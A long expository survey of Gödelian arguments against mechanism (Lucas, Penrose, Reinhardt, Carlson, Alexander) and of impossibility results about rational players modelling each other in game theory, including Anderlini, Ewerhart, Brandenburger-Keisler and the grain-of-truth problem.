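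Hilary Putnam had also found a logical error in Lucas's argument. "I can see that if T is consistent, G is true" does not imply "if T is consistent, I can see that G is true". Lucas answered that, granted T's consistency, he could follow Gödel's argument to its end. But his conclusion would still depend on that assumption, and T itself can prove that if T is consistent, G is true. The puzzle proof that 2 = 1 went wrong in a similar way, by treating an assumed statement as a proved one.

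### Supposing that one is a given theory

The simpler of the two arguments in the physicist Roger Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* concludes that mathematicians don't rely on a procedure they can know to be sound. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this, since it leaves open that they rely on a sound procedure without knowing that it is sound. Penrose had argued that people would recognise the procedure's axioms as true and its rules as valid. But Chalmers points out that if the procedure simulates a whole brain, rewriting it as axioms and rules could produce rules about as complicated as the brain itself.

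The other argument, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to critics, doesn't require anyone to inspect the procedure. In it, "I am F" means that the theory F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans.

1. Suppose that I am F, whether or not I know it.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F plus the axiom "I am F". By supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
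4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. I have now established "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, including this.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, contrary to step 4.
7. So I am not F, and the same goes for any other theory.

Step 2 requires me to know that my own methods are sound. Without that knowledge, I haven't established the conditional in step 5.

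Chalmers, using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, replied that this knowledge alone causes the contradiction. A reasoner who meets conditions like D1 to D3 and believes in their own consistency is inconsistent, as Smullyan showed for his type 4 reasoners. This can be proved without assuming that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs, so the contradiction is no evidence against the supposition that I am F. Chalmers is willing to grant that human reasoning is fundamentally sound, but denies that we can know this beyond doubt.

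Penrose thought this went too far, and described a reasoner who asserts all the true statements of the form "this computation never halts" and nothing else. The reasoner can believe, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. The self-referential sentence that would cause trouble doesn't have the permitted form, so the reasoner never has to assert it.

The example shows that one kind of self-trust is coherent, but it doesn't show that Penrose's argument is coherent. The reasoner's belief in its own soundness doesn't have the form permitted for its assertions, and neither do claims such as "I am F" and "F′ is sound", which the seven steps have to use. To call F′ sound, I need a notion of truth that applies to statements about what I can prove. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the premises are inconsistent if Penrose's notions of truth and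 knowability are unrestricted. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or add further presuppositions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory can straightforwardly formalise the argument. He finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but judges the result implausible.

### The paradox behind the argument

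Schwarz raised a more basic objection to Lucas in 2025. Step 6 of Lucas's argument assumes that I can come to know a sentence by working through a proof of it from things I know. The Knower paradox uses the same assumption, together with factivity, to derive a contradiction. If the right response to the paradox is that working through a proof sometimes fails to give knowledge, Lucas can't assume without argument that working through Gödel's proof gives knowledge of G.

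Schwarz had not seen this objection before, but Benacerraf had come close to it. In an appendix to his 1967 paper, Benacerraf applied the principle that whatever I can prove is true to a sentence equivalent to "I can't prove this", and derived a contradiction without assuming that I am a machine. He admitted that this cast serious doubt even on his modest conclusion, and hoped the principles he needed would survive.

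None of the readers who commented on the essay up to April 2026 defended Lucas or Penrose. The nearest thing to a defence is Penrose's 1996 reply to McCullough, who had confronted him with a sentence stating that it was not itself one of Penrose's unassailable beliefs. Penrose called this a travesty of his argument, which concerned the methods of mathematicians in general, and again limited the statements in question to those about computations that never halt. This restriction may exclude sentences like McCullough's, but it gives no independent reason to think that a reasoner can know its methods are sound.

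### What a machine can know about itself

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt found a way to test the reply that a mind may be a machine without knowing which one. He treated "the agent knows that" as an operator, which blocks the usual construction of the Knower. In his system, the agent knows the axioms of PA and every logical truth, and it can use modus ponens. Whatever it knows is true, and if it knows A, it knows that it knows A. The agent knows that all these principles hold of itself, so it knows that it is sound. Koellner notes how idealised this agent is, since most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

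Reinhardt distinguished three claims about such an agent:

- **Weak thesis:** some program lists exactly what the agent knows.
- **Strong thesis:** the agent knows that some program does this.
- **Super-strong thesis:** there is a particular program which the agent knows does this.

He proved that the super-strong thesis contradicts the principles about knowledge. An agent that knows its own program can also work out programs for parts of what it knows. One of these lists every number n for which the agent knows "program n never lists n". Let e be the number of this program. The agent can then reason as follows:

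1. Program e lists n if and only if I know that program n never lists n.
2. So program e lists e if and only if I know that program e never lists e.
3. Suppose program e does list e. Then I know that it never does. What I know is true, so it never does, which is a contradiction.
4. So program e never lists e.

The agent has proved line 4, so it knows line 4. By line 2, program e then lists e, which contradicts line 4. Line 3 uses the agent's soundness, so the agent could not have reached line 4 without knowing that it is sound.

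Reinhardt also proved that the weak thesis is consistent with his principles and conjectured that the strong thesis is too, which Timothy Carlson proved in 2000. Carlson's agent knows that some number e makes line 1 true and that the program with that number never lists e. But it doesn't know which number this is, so it never learns line 4 for any particular program. As Koellner explains, knowing that you are some machine differs from knowing which machine you are, and confusing the two may have misled people into thinking they had refuted mechanism.

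In conversations that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel said that if a theorem-proving computer were equivalent to our mathematical intuition, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it was correct.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, built an agent that, unlike Carlson's, knows its own specification but does not know that it is correct. For each number n, there is a theory that contains arithmetic, Reinhardt's principles except factivity, the claim "what I know is exactly what program n lists", and the statement that the agent knows each of these axioms. Some program lists the consequences of this theory, and one can compute that program's number from n. Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, then guarantees an n for which program n lists exactly those consequences. The machine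 that knows them is therefore right about its own code.

Alexander shows that all the axioms are true of this machine, so whatever it knows is true. But the machine can't give this proof itself. It knows line 1, and line 4 is true, but it can't get past line 3. Because it knows its own code, it can translate "I know A" into a claim about what a program lists, so Löb's theorem applies. The machine therefore knows "if I know A, then A" only when it already knows A, and it can't even know that it is consistent.

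All the agents in this comparison know only truths. They differ in what they know about themselves:

| Agent | Knows it is sound | Knows it is some program | Knows which program | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-strong thesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carlson's agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alexander's machine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the possible agents can complete Lucas's argument. Carlson's agent can infer A from "I know A" for every A, but it can't identify the Gödel sentence of its own program. Alexander's machine can write down its own Gödel sentence but can't conclude that the sentence is true. Carlson's agent can trust itself partly because its language is limited. If it could name its own sentences and say which of them it knows, as Perlis thinks a reasoner should be able to, the Knower paradox would return.

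*Provability of Consistency*, a paper from November 2026, argues that a machine doesn't need the sentence that Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving. It holds that genuine consistency concerns a system's actual derivations, and that PA can verify its own consistency in that sense. This gives some reassurance about each derivation, but PA still doesn't prove the single general statement that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Lucas's argument depends on that general statement, and Weaver's machine M could likewise prove every instance but not the generalisation.

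Alexander also reports results about several machines that know things about one another. If they are ordered with no infinite descending sequence, each machine can know the exact code of every machine, including its own, and the soundness of those below it. In a different arrangement, each machine also knows its own soundness, but it knows the exact codes of only the machines below it and knows only that the rest, including itself, have some code. If the order has an infinite descending sequence, like the one through the thesis advisors, no such machines can exist if they must also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. Neither arrangement lets two machines each know the other's code and soundness, because they can't each be below the other.

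## The view that rational players cannot fully model rational opponents

In Alexander's arrangements, a machine can know both another machine's code and that it is sound only if the other machine ranks below it. Players in a game have no such ranking. Game theorists often assume *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, and so on without end. Each player can then predict the others by inferring truth from belief. If Ben is rational and believes that a move is best for him, then it is best for him, so Ada can predict his move by working out which one is best for him. But his best move depends on what Ada will do, and he has to predict her in the same way.

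Several results show that such predictions must sometimes fail, even for players with unlimited time and memory. Some of these results treat a player as a program, some as a reasoner who relies on proofs, and others simply as someone who considers some possibilities and rules out others.

### Players as machines

In the 1980s, game theorists disagreed about how rational players should behave when a move can reveal information about the player who makes it. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) could name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for such games, each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part of the essay, Binmore (1988) explored what it would take to model rational players as Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and unlimited memory.

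Suppose the players exchange their complete programs before the game starts. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponent exactly, since a universal machine can run any program it receives. But if Ada's program begins by running Ben's, and Ben's begins by running Ada's, neither ever makes a move. Binmore concluded that a machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and play the game with them, and that perfect rationality is in this sense unattainable.

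In 1990 the economist Luca Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even if the machine tries to predict its opponent by analysing the opponent's code instead of running it.

The game of Matching Pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins if the coins agree, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the opponent shows, the matcher has a correct move, which is to show the same. Suppose a machine called Predictor plays the matcher, always makes a move, and always makes the correct one. We can then build an opponent called Contrary:

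1. Contrary reads Predictor's program and works out what Predictor shows when it plays against Contrary. It needs its own code for this, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have it.
2. Contrary shows the other side of the coin.

Predictor always makes a move, so Contrary's calculation ends and Contrary makes a move too. Predictor's move is then wrong, which contradicts the supposition. The construction works however Predictor makes its predictions, as long as Predictor always makes a move. A machine that runs its opponent and copies the result never makes a wrong move, but when it meets Contrary, neither machine ever moves.

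Contrary wins when the coins differ, so it does what a rational opponent in its position would want to do, although it may look designed only to make Predictor fail. Anderlini showed that the impossibility remains even if one considers only machines that optimise in the economist's sense.

Anderlini also attributed the result to the fact that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational. A player's program might first run some other program *p* and make the best move only if *p* stops. Determining whether this player ever makes the best move requires determining whether *p* stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that for every *p*. So Ada can't always establish that Ben is rational, even if she knows all of his code. She can in easy cases, such as a program that shows heads every time, but no test works for every opponent.

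A forum post, *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, reaches a similar conclusion without any opponent. In its example, an agent answers "yes" or "no" to whether some program stops, and earns more for the correct answer. An agent that always chose the option with the higher payoff would answer every such question correctly, which no program can do.

The definition in this argument is demanding because it counts an agent as rational only if the agent picks what is in fact best. For beliefs, that would mean being sound and always reaching an answer. A matcher who tosses the coin isn't irrational by the ordinary standard of reasoning well from the evidence. If Contrary can't foresee the toss, the matcher wins half the time, even though Contrary knows the matcher's program. Anderlini's theorem rules out players who never make a mistake about each other, but it allows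 players who do as well as they can with what they know.

### Knowing the opponent's program

Contrary wins because it has Predictor's code. In a single round, Ada would do better against Ben, who knows nothing about her program and follows a fixed program that she can read. If Ben's program always produces a move, she can run it and choose her reply. But in a game that goes on forever, she also has to work out how Ben will react to everything she might do.

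Economists had often modelled players in repeated games as finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. For any strategy that an automaton can follow, some automaton follows a *best response*, a strategy that does at least as well as any other against it. But there may be no automaton that can find this best response. Turing machines can find it, but the difficulty remains if all the players are Turing machines. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that in many repeated games with discounting, where later payoffs count for less, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

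The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives an explicit construction for players who care about their long-run average payoff. It uses a numbered list of all programs, each of which is given its own number as input. Group A contains the programs that stop and output 0, and group B contains those that stop and output something else. The rest never stop on that input.

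Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the construction has Ben test Ada. In rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, he asks her whether programs 1, 2, 3 and so on belong to group A or group B. She answers by cooperating for group A or defecting for group B. If the program belongs to neither group, Ben accepts either answer. He doesn't know the correct answers in advance, but in every round he runs the programs on his list a little further. If he finds that one of her past answers was wrong, he defects forever. Otherwise he cooperates, as long as she cooperates in the rounds without a question.

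Ben's strategy is computable because each round requires a finite calculation. If Ada answers every question correctly, she averages 3, since the questions become too rare to affect the average. If she ever gives a wrong answer, Ben will eventually discover it, because every program in group A or B stops at some point. She then averages at most 1. Her best response is therefore to answer every question correctly.

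No program can always stop and output 1 for every program in group A and 0 for every program in group B. Suppose a program *k* did, and was given its own number. If it outputs 0, it belongs to group A, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, it belongs to group B, so it should have output 0. Any computable strategy that Ada adopts will therefore give a wrong answer sooner or later.

Ada's problem is that no computer can follow the best response to Ben, even though one can describe it in a sentence. She doesn't lack information about him, since she has his whole program and he never randomises.

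Ben's strategy is what Fortnow and Whang call vengeful, because one bad answer ruins the rest of the game. Judging Ada against such a strategy may seem unfair, so they allow a grace period, after which they compare a player only with strategies that made the same opening moves. Even then, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategy has a best response but no computable response that comes close, although a program can follow the strategy itself in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical calculation. Whatever computable response a player uses, and however long the grace period, another strategy with the same opening moves earns nearly a full point more per round.

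For average payoffs, Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which two-player games have this property. Ben needs a way to reward and punish Ada, so he must have a move that keeps her below the highest payoff in the game whatever she does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he can hold her to 1 by defecting or let her get up to 4 by cooperating. In Matching Pennies he has no such move, because Ada can win against either heads or tails. If she has his program, she can run it to predict his next move and choose the winning reply. Fortnow and Whang found a single computable strategy for repeated Matching Pennies that does as well against every polynomial-time opponent as any possible strategy.

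Matching Pennies shows that the two obstacles are distinct. Anderlini's argument applies to the game when the opponent can read your program, but the examiner's strategy doesn't work there because the examiner has nothing to threaten you with.

In the games where Ben can reward and punish, Dargaj and Simonsen also construct a computable strategy that has no best response, even for a player with unlimited powers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Ben can defect until Ada first defects. If that happens in round *t*, he then cooperates except in rounds whose number is a multiple of *t* + 1. Once Ada has defected, she does best to keep defecting. She averages 2.5 if she starts in round 1, 3.7 if she starts in round 9, and 3.97 if she starts in round 99. Waiting one more round always raises her average, but if she never defects she gets nothing. If being rational means playing a best response,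 no player can be rational against this strategy.

Dargaj and Simonsen show that the examiner's strategy, though it looks contrived, can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. So Ben need not be foolish to play it. But no program can follow the other player's strategy in that equilibrium. An actual program eventually fails a question, and the examiner then defects permanently. If Ada's program also defects from then on, each player gets 1 per round instead of the 3 they could have had. A programmer who expects to meet other programs therefore has little reason to write an examiner. The theorems refute the claim that a rational player can always find a best response to an opponent whose program they know, but they don't show that players will often meet an opponent of this kind.

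### A game that depends on the consistency of arithmetic

*Undecidable Statements in Game Theory* (Ewerhart, 1997) returns to players who reason by proof. Its main example is a small game in which Ada (player 1) chooses a row and Ben (player 2) chooses a column. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

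Ada gets 1 if she chooses row 0, whatever Ben does. If she chooses row 1, she gets 1 when Ben chooses column 0 and less when he chooses column 1. Ben gets 1 if his column number matches her row number. Both players are *cautious*, meaning they give some probability, however small, to every strategy they haven't ruled out.

Common knowledge of cautious rationality leads to a contradiction in this game. Suppose Ada can't rule out column 1. Then she must choose row 0, since row 1 carries a risk and has no advantage. Ben can work this out, so he chooses column 0. But Ada can work that out too, so she *can* rule out column 1. Now suppose she does rule it out. Both rows then give her 1, so she might choose either. Ben has to allow for both, and he could reasonably choose column 1 if he thinks row 1 is likely enough, so Ada can't rule it out.

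Ewerhart removes the contradiction by specifying when a player rules out an opponent's strategy. A strategy is *impossible* for a player if the player's being rational implies that they don't choose it, and *provably impossible* if PA proves this implication. A player rules out an opponent's strategy only if it is provably impossible, and then chooses a cautious best response to the remaining strategies.

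This definition is circular, because whether Ada is rational depends on what PA can prove about a rational Ben, and vice versa. A version of the diagonal lemma that handles several sentences at once shows that suitable definitions exist. Ewerhart calls the result commonly assumed rationality and treats it as the counterpart of common knowledge of rationality.

The game now has a definite solution:

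1. Row 0 is always a best response for Ada, so PA proves that it is possible. If PA also proved row 0 impossible, PA would be inconsistent. And if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including this. So Ben can rule out row 0 if and only if PA is inconsistent.
2. Column 1 is impossible for Ben exactly when he can rule out row 1 but not row 0. By step 1, this happens exactly when PA is consistent and proves that row 1 is impossible.
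3. Suppose PA proved that column 1 is impossible. By step 2, PA would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would be inconsistent, so it would also prove that column 0 is impossible.
4. Ada therefore never rules out column 1 without ruling out column 0 as well. But row 1 is a best response for her only if she has ruled out column 1 and not column 0. So row 1 is impossible.
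5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so row 1 is provably impossible, and Ben rules it out.
6. Step 2 now simplifies. Column 1 is impossible for Ben if and only if PA is consistent.

PA is consistent, so Ben never chooses column 1. But PA can't prove that he never does, because it would then prove its own consistency. Ada has to allow for column 1, so she chooses row 0. Ben chooses column 0, and each of them gets 1.

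The contradictory argument went wrong when it inferred the false claim "Ada can rule out column 1" from the true claim "Ben will not choose column 1". Ewerhart thinks the same confusion between truth and provability underlies several 1990s papers by Kaushik Basu, Tilman Börgers and Larry Samuelson, which concluded that nobody can define rational behaviour in games.

Ewerhart proves that a mechanical procedure can determine, for any game of this kind with finitely many strategies, which strategies are possible and which of them PA can prove to be possible or impossible. Complexity therefore doesn't explain Ada's ignorance. At least one strategy is always possible. An onlooker who trusts PA can run the procedure and learn that Ben will not choose column 1. Ada can run it too, but she can't turn the answer into a proof in PA.

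Ada might try to avoid this by adopting the axiom that PA is consistent. If Ben adopts it too, and each knows that the other has, the six steps apply to the stronger theory. Column 1 is then impossible if and only if the stronger theory is consistent, and neither player can prove that it is consistent. If only Ada adopts the axiom and Ben still takes her to reason in PA, she can prove that he never chooses column 1. Both rows are then equally good for her, and Ben is wrong to rule out row 1. So she can predict him completely, but only because he reasons in a weaker theory and is mistaken about her.

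Ada loses nothing in this game by being unable to predict Ben, but in Ewerhart's other example she can. That example is a short centipede game, in which players take turns to stop or continue. If Ada stops at once, she gets 2 and Ben gets −1. If she continues and Ben stops, she gets 0 and he gets 1. If both continue, Ada chooses between getting 3 while Ben gets 0 and getting 1 while Ben gets 2.

Backward induction, the usual analysis, starts at the end of the game. There, Ada would take the 3 and leave Ben with nothing, so Ben would stop before she could. Ada should therefore stop at once and take her 2. Ewerhart's players use a slightly different rule here, which treats a provably impossible strategy as infinitely less likely than the others. PA proves that Ada would not choose the last outcome, in which she gets 1. But the statement that Ben never continues is again equivalent to the consistency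 of PA. Since Ada can't prove that Ben would stop, she can still rationally continue in the hope of getting 3. If she does, Ben stops and she gets 0.

A human player who is as sure as most mathematicians that arithmetic is consistent would conclude that Ben will stop, and would therefore take the 2. The example applies to players who rule things out only by proof within a shared theory. Ewerhart attributes the problem to this sharing, and proposes giving each player a private model of the other.

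### Beliefs that no model can contain

*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) still finds a limit when it describes players only by the possibilities they consider, rather than as programs or theorem provers.

Their *belief models* have two players, Ann and Bob, and a set of states for each. A state of Ann's is a complete description of her, including which of Bob's states she considers possible. She must consider at least one of them possible. Bob's states describe him in the same way. The model then defines two attitudes:

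- Ann **believes** a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible.
- Ann **assumes** a statement about Bob if she believes it and also considers possible every state of his in which it is true.

An assumption is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Suppose Bob's states differ only in whether he will play rock, paper or scissors, and Ann considers only rock and paper possible. She assumes that he will play rock or paper. She also believes that he will play one of the three, but she doesn't assume it, because she has ruled out scissors.

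Cautious players need assumptions as well as beliefs. If Ada believes that Ben is rational, she may still have ruled out some of the things a rational Ben could do, but if she *assumes* that he is rational, she has ruled out none of them. Game theorists use assumption to study the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, which, like row 1, never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

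Now consider the following description of Ann:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes this. Since she does believe it, she must think his assumption is right, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. Now suppose she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong. Then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she must believe that his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can be in the position that the sentence describes.

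Stated in ordinary language, this argument resembles the Liar paradox because it relies on the word "wrong". It also doesn't carefully separate what Ann believes from what she believes about her own beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof avoids both problems. Say that one state *sees* another if a player in the first state considers the second possible. Call a state of Ann's *unseen* if none of Bob's states that it sees can see it in return. This condition replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", since it means that in every state Ann considers possible for Bob, he has ruled out her actual state.

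Suppose Ann is in state *x* and believes that Bob assumes she is in an unseen state. By the definitions of belief and assumption, each of Bob's states that *x* sees must see all of Ann's unseen states and no others.

1. If *x* is unseen, take any state of Bob's that *x* sees. It sees all the unseen states, so it sees *x*. But then *x* isn't unseen.
2. If *x* is not unseen, one of Bob's states that *x* sees must also see *x*. But that state sees only unseen states, so *x* is unseen.

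Step 1 needs the full definition of assumption. If Bob merely believed that Ann was in an unseen state, he might have ruled out *x* for some other reason, and there would be no contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler confirm that the distinction matters by constructing models in which, for every statement about one player that is true in at least one state, the other player has a state in which they believe it.

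They call a belief model *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state of that player, the other player has a state in which they assume it. They prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Every model has at least one *hole*, a statement about one player that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes.

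They also prove where to look. In any model, there is a hole at one or more of the following:

1. a statement that is true in every state, such as "Bob is Bob";
2. Bob rules out nothing;
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing;
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing;
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong;
6. Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

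If there are no holes at the first four statements, then Ann has an unseen state, so statement 5 is true in some state. If there is no hole at statement 5 either, Bob has a state in which he assumes it, so statement 6 is true in some state. But by the argument above, Ann can't even believe statement 6, so there is a hole there. Brandenburger and Keisler give an example of a model with no hole at any of the first five statements, so statement 6 can't be dropped from the list.

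Different models can omit different beliefs. Assuming "Bob rules out nothing" is coherent, but the theorem shows that a model that includes this belief and the others on the list down to statement 5 must omit the last one.

A simpler result, which Brandenburger published earlier, covers languages in which every set of states counts as a statement. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members, so if Ann has no more states than Bob, she has too few to assume each set of his states separately. This counting argument fails for a language with only as many statements as there are whole numbers, because an infinite set of states is large enough for those. The theorem about first-order logic covers such languages as well.

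Other work has looked for the cause of the paradox. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) presents it as a diagonal argument between two people, and extends it to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that a third player assumes something about Ann. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares it with Moore's paradox about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it." That sentence may be true of someone, but they can't believe it if their beliefs are consistent and they have positive introspection, meaning that whenever they believe something, they believe that they believe it. Without positive introspection, they can believe it. Yamada shows that Ann's belief about Bob, however, is impossible whenever her beliefs are consistent, even if she has no insight into them. So Ahrenbach's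 remedy for Löb's theorem, giving up positive introspection, wouldn't help here.

A hole in a model may also limit real players. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that if game theorists can describe players in first-order logic, it would be odd to deny the players the same language. In that case, there are statements that the players can think about but cannot assume. One could reply that the limit applies to the theorist who draws up the list of possible states, not to Ann. The absence of the sixth belief on the list wouldn't matter, since Ann can't hold it without contradiction.

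At least two well-known attempts to justify solutions of games by the players' beliefs about each other's rationality use complete models, including one that justifies the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. No model is complete for all of first-order logic, so theorists who take this approach have to restrict what the players can express.

### Gödel, undecidability and Russell

All these arguments are diagonal. Each constructs a program, a sentence or a set of states that does not match whatever was supposed to capture it. But the arguments rest on different theorems, so they apply to different players.

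Only Ewerhart's examples rest on Gödel's second theorem. They concern a player who rules out an opponent's strategy if and only if a certain theory proves that the opponent won't use it. If Ada can rule out column 1 on other grounds, such as a reliable witness's report that Ben never chooses it, the six steps no longer apply to her.

Anderlini's theorem and the examiner's strategy both depend on undecidability, the fact that no program can answer every question of a certain type. They apply to any player that is a program, whether or not it proves anything. Someone with a magical device that could tell whether any program stops would pass all of Ben's examinations. The device wouldn't help against an examiner who also had one, because that examiner could ask about programs that use the device.

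Brandenburger and Keisler's formal theorem resembles Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Ann's unseen states correspond to Russell's set, with "sees" in place of "has as a member". The theorem does not involve proofs or programs, so it holds even for players of unlimited intelligence.

Brandenburger and Keisler show that no contradiction follows if only one player has unlimited intelligence. If Ann has a state for every nonempty set of Bob's states, she can assume anything about him that could be true. The contradiction appears only when Bob must also be able to assume anything about Ann that could be true.

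## The view that rational opponents can be modelled with suitable tools

Each impossibility result about rational players depends on some feature of the players. Brandenburger and Keisler give them a language with all of first-order logic, Ewerhart makes them reason in one shared theory, and Contrary can reverse Predictor's move because that move is definite. Several authors still model a rational opponent but change one of these features.

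### Beliefs without "not"

Brandenburger and Keisler found that belief models can be complete if the players' language is slightly less expressive than the theorist's. This *positive* language has "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but lacks "not". For any two players who each have a finite or countably infinite number of strategies, they construct a belief model that is complete for this language, so each player can assume any positive statement that is true of the other in some state.

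The impossibility theorem still applies to such a model, so the positive language cannot express the statement that Ann's state is unseen. The players can express the opposite, that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's that sees her own. The paradox can't arise because Bob can't express the statement he would have to assume.

Removing "not" barely limits what the players can say about moves. If Ann can show only heads or tails, "Ann doesn't show heads" means the same as the positive statement "Ann shows tails".

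In the construction, a player's state consists of a strategy and a *type*, which determines what the player considers possible about the other. The types are the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and two types are close if they share a long initial stretch. A set of states is closed if it contains every state that its members come arbitrarily close to. Brandenburger and Keisler assign the types so that, for every nonempty closed set of Bob's states, Ann has a type that assumes exactly that set, and vice versa. Cantor's counting argument doesn't rule this out, because there are no more closed sets than sequences.

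In the basic version of this model, every positive statement defines a closed set, so some type assumes it. "And", "or", the quantifiers and the two attitudes all preserve closedness. Negation doesn't, because states outside a closed set can come arbitrarily close to a state inside it.

Such restrictions leave enough beliefs for some standard results in game theory. In 2002, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi used complete models to justify extensive-form rationalizability, a way of ruling out strategies in games with several moves. Brandenburger and Keisler, with Amanda Friedenberg, used them to justify the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. If players move in turn and see every earlier move, both methods lead to the backward-induction outcome, except in games with certain payoff ties. Both analyses effectively restrict the players' language through topological conditions,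 as the positive models do.

However, these results have not been derived in the positive language itself. The two analyses represent beliefs with special kinds of probability, while the positive models represent only what a player considers possible. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether a single logic can express rationality and belief in rationality, have a complete model for every game, and yield the well-known solutions.

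### A private model of the opponent

Ewerhart proposes that each player have a private model of the opponent. The model would describe what the opponent assumes, how they draw conclusions, and how those conclusions affect their choice. If Ada assumes that Ben is rational, her model must also include what she thinks he assumes about her, which need not match what she really assumes.

In the short centipede game, for example, Ada could privately accept that PA is consistent while modelling Ben as reasoning in PA and expecting her to do the same. She can then prove that Ben would stop if she continued, so she stops at once and takes her 2. Ben is wrong about which theory she uses, but he rules out only one of her strategies, continuing and then choosing 1 over 3 at the end, which she would never play.

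Ewerhart argues that private models avoid undecidability, or at one point only that they mitigate it, but proves no theorem about them. As in Ewerhart's other game, Ada can predict Ben only because he reasons in a weaker theory than hers. A private model therefore doesn't help her with an opponent who shares her theory and knows that she uses it.

### Learning and the grain of truth

If Ada plays the same game against Ben many times, she can learn his strategy instead of deducing it. She begins with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each strategy he might be following, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round.

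In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can succeed in games that repeat forever. Their players see all past moves, know their own payoffs, and maximise their expected total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less. Each player's prior must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives nonzero probability to the strategies the others really follow. The players then learn to predict the course of play. Eventually they behave almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

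Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, observe that Ada doesn't need to know Ben's payoffs. Knowing them wouldn't help her, because she doesn't assume that he plays optimally. She predicts his moves from what he has done so far, not from his rationality.

Priors that contain a grain of truth are hard to find when all the players are rational. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each expects the other to follow a strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until I see a defection, then defect forever", where *t* may be infinite. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, some best response has the same form. The player cooperates until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defects first. If both priors give every such strategy nonzero probability,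 both contain a grain of truth. The players then either cooperate forever or defect forever after some round.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this set of strategies stops working if one adds Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response to the larger set may lie outside it, so each player may do something that the other considered impossible. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two players who are each other's environment can't both meet this requirement.

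The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all strategies is too large, since a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The computable strategies are few enough, but a best response to one may not be computable.

### Why ordinary learners fail

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that, in a large class of two-player repeated games with discounting, no beliefs meet three conditions. The theorem generalises results that Nachbar published in 1997. Say that a player *anticipates* a strategy if their prior allows for it. In outline, the conditions are:

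- **Learnability:** if each player follows a strategy that the other anticipates, both learn to predict the course of play.
- **Diversity:** the players anticipate a rich set of strategies. If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one whose moves all have more than some minimum probability under the original.
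- **Consistency:** each player anticipates at least one strategy that is a best response, or nearly one, for the other.

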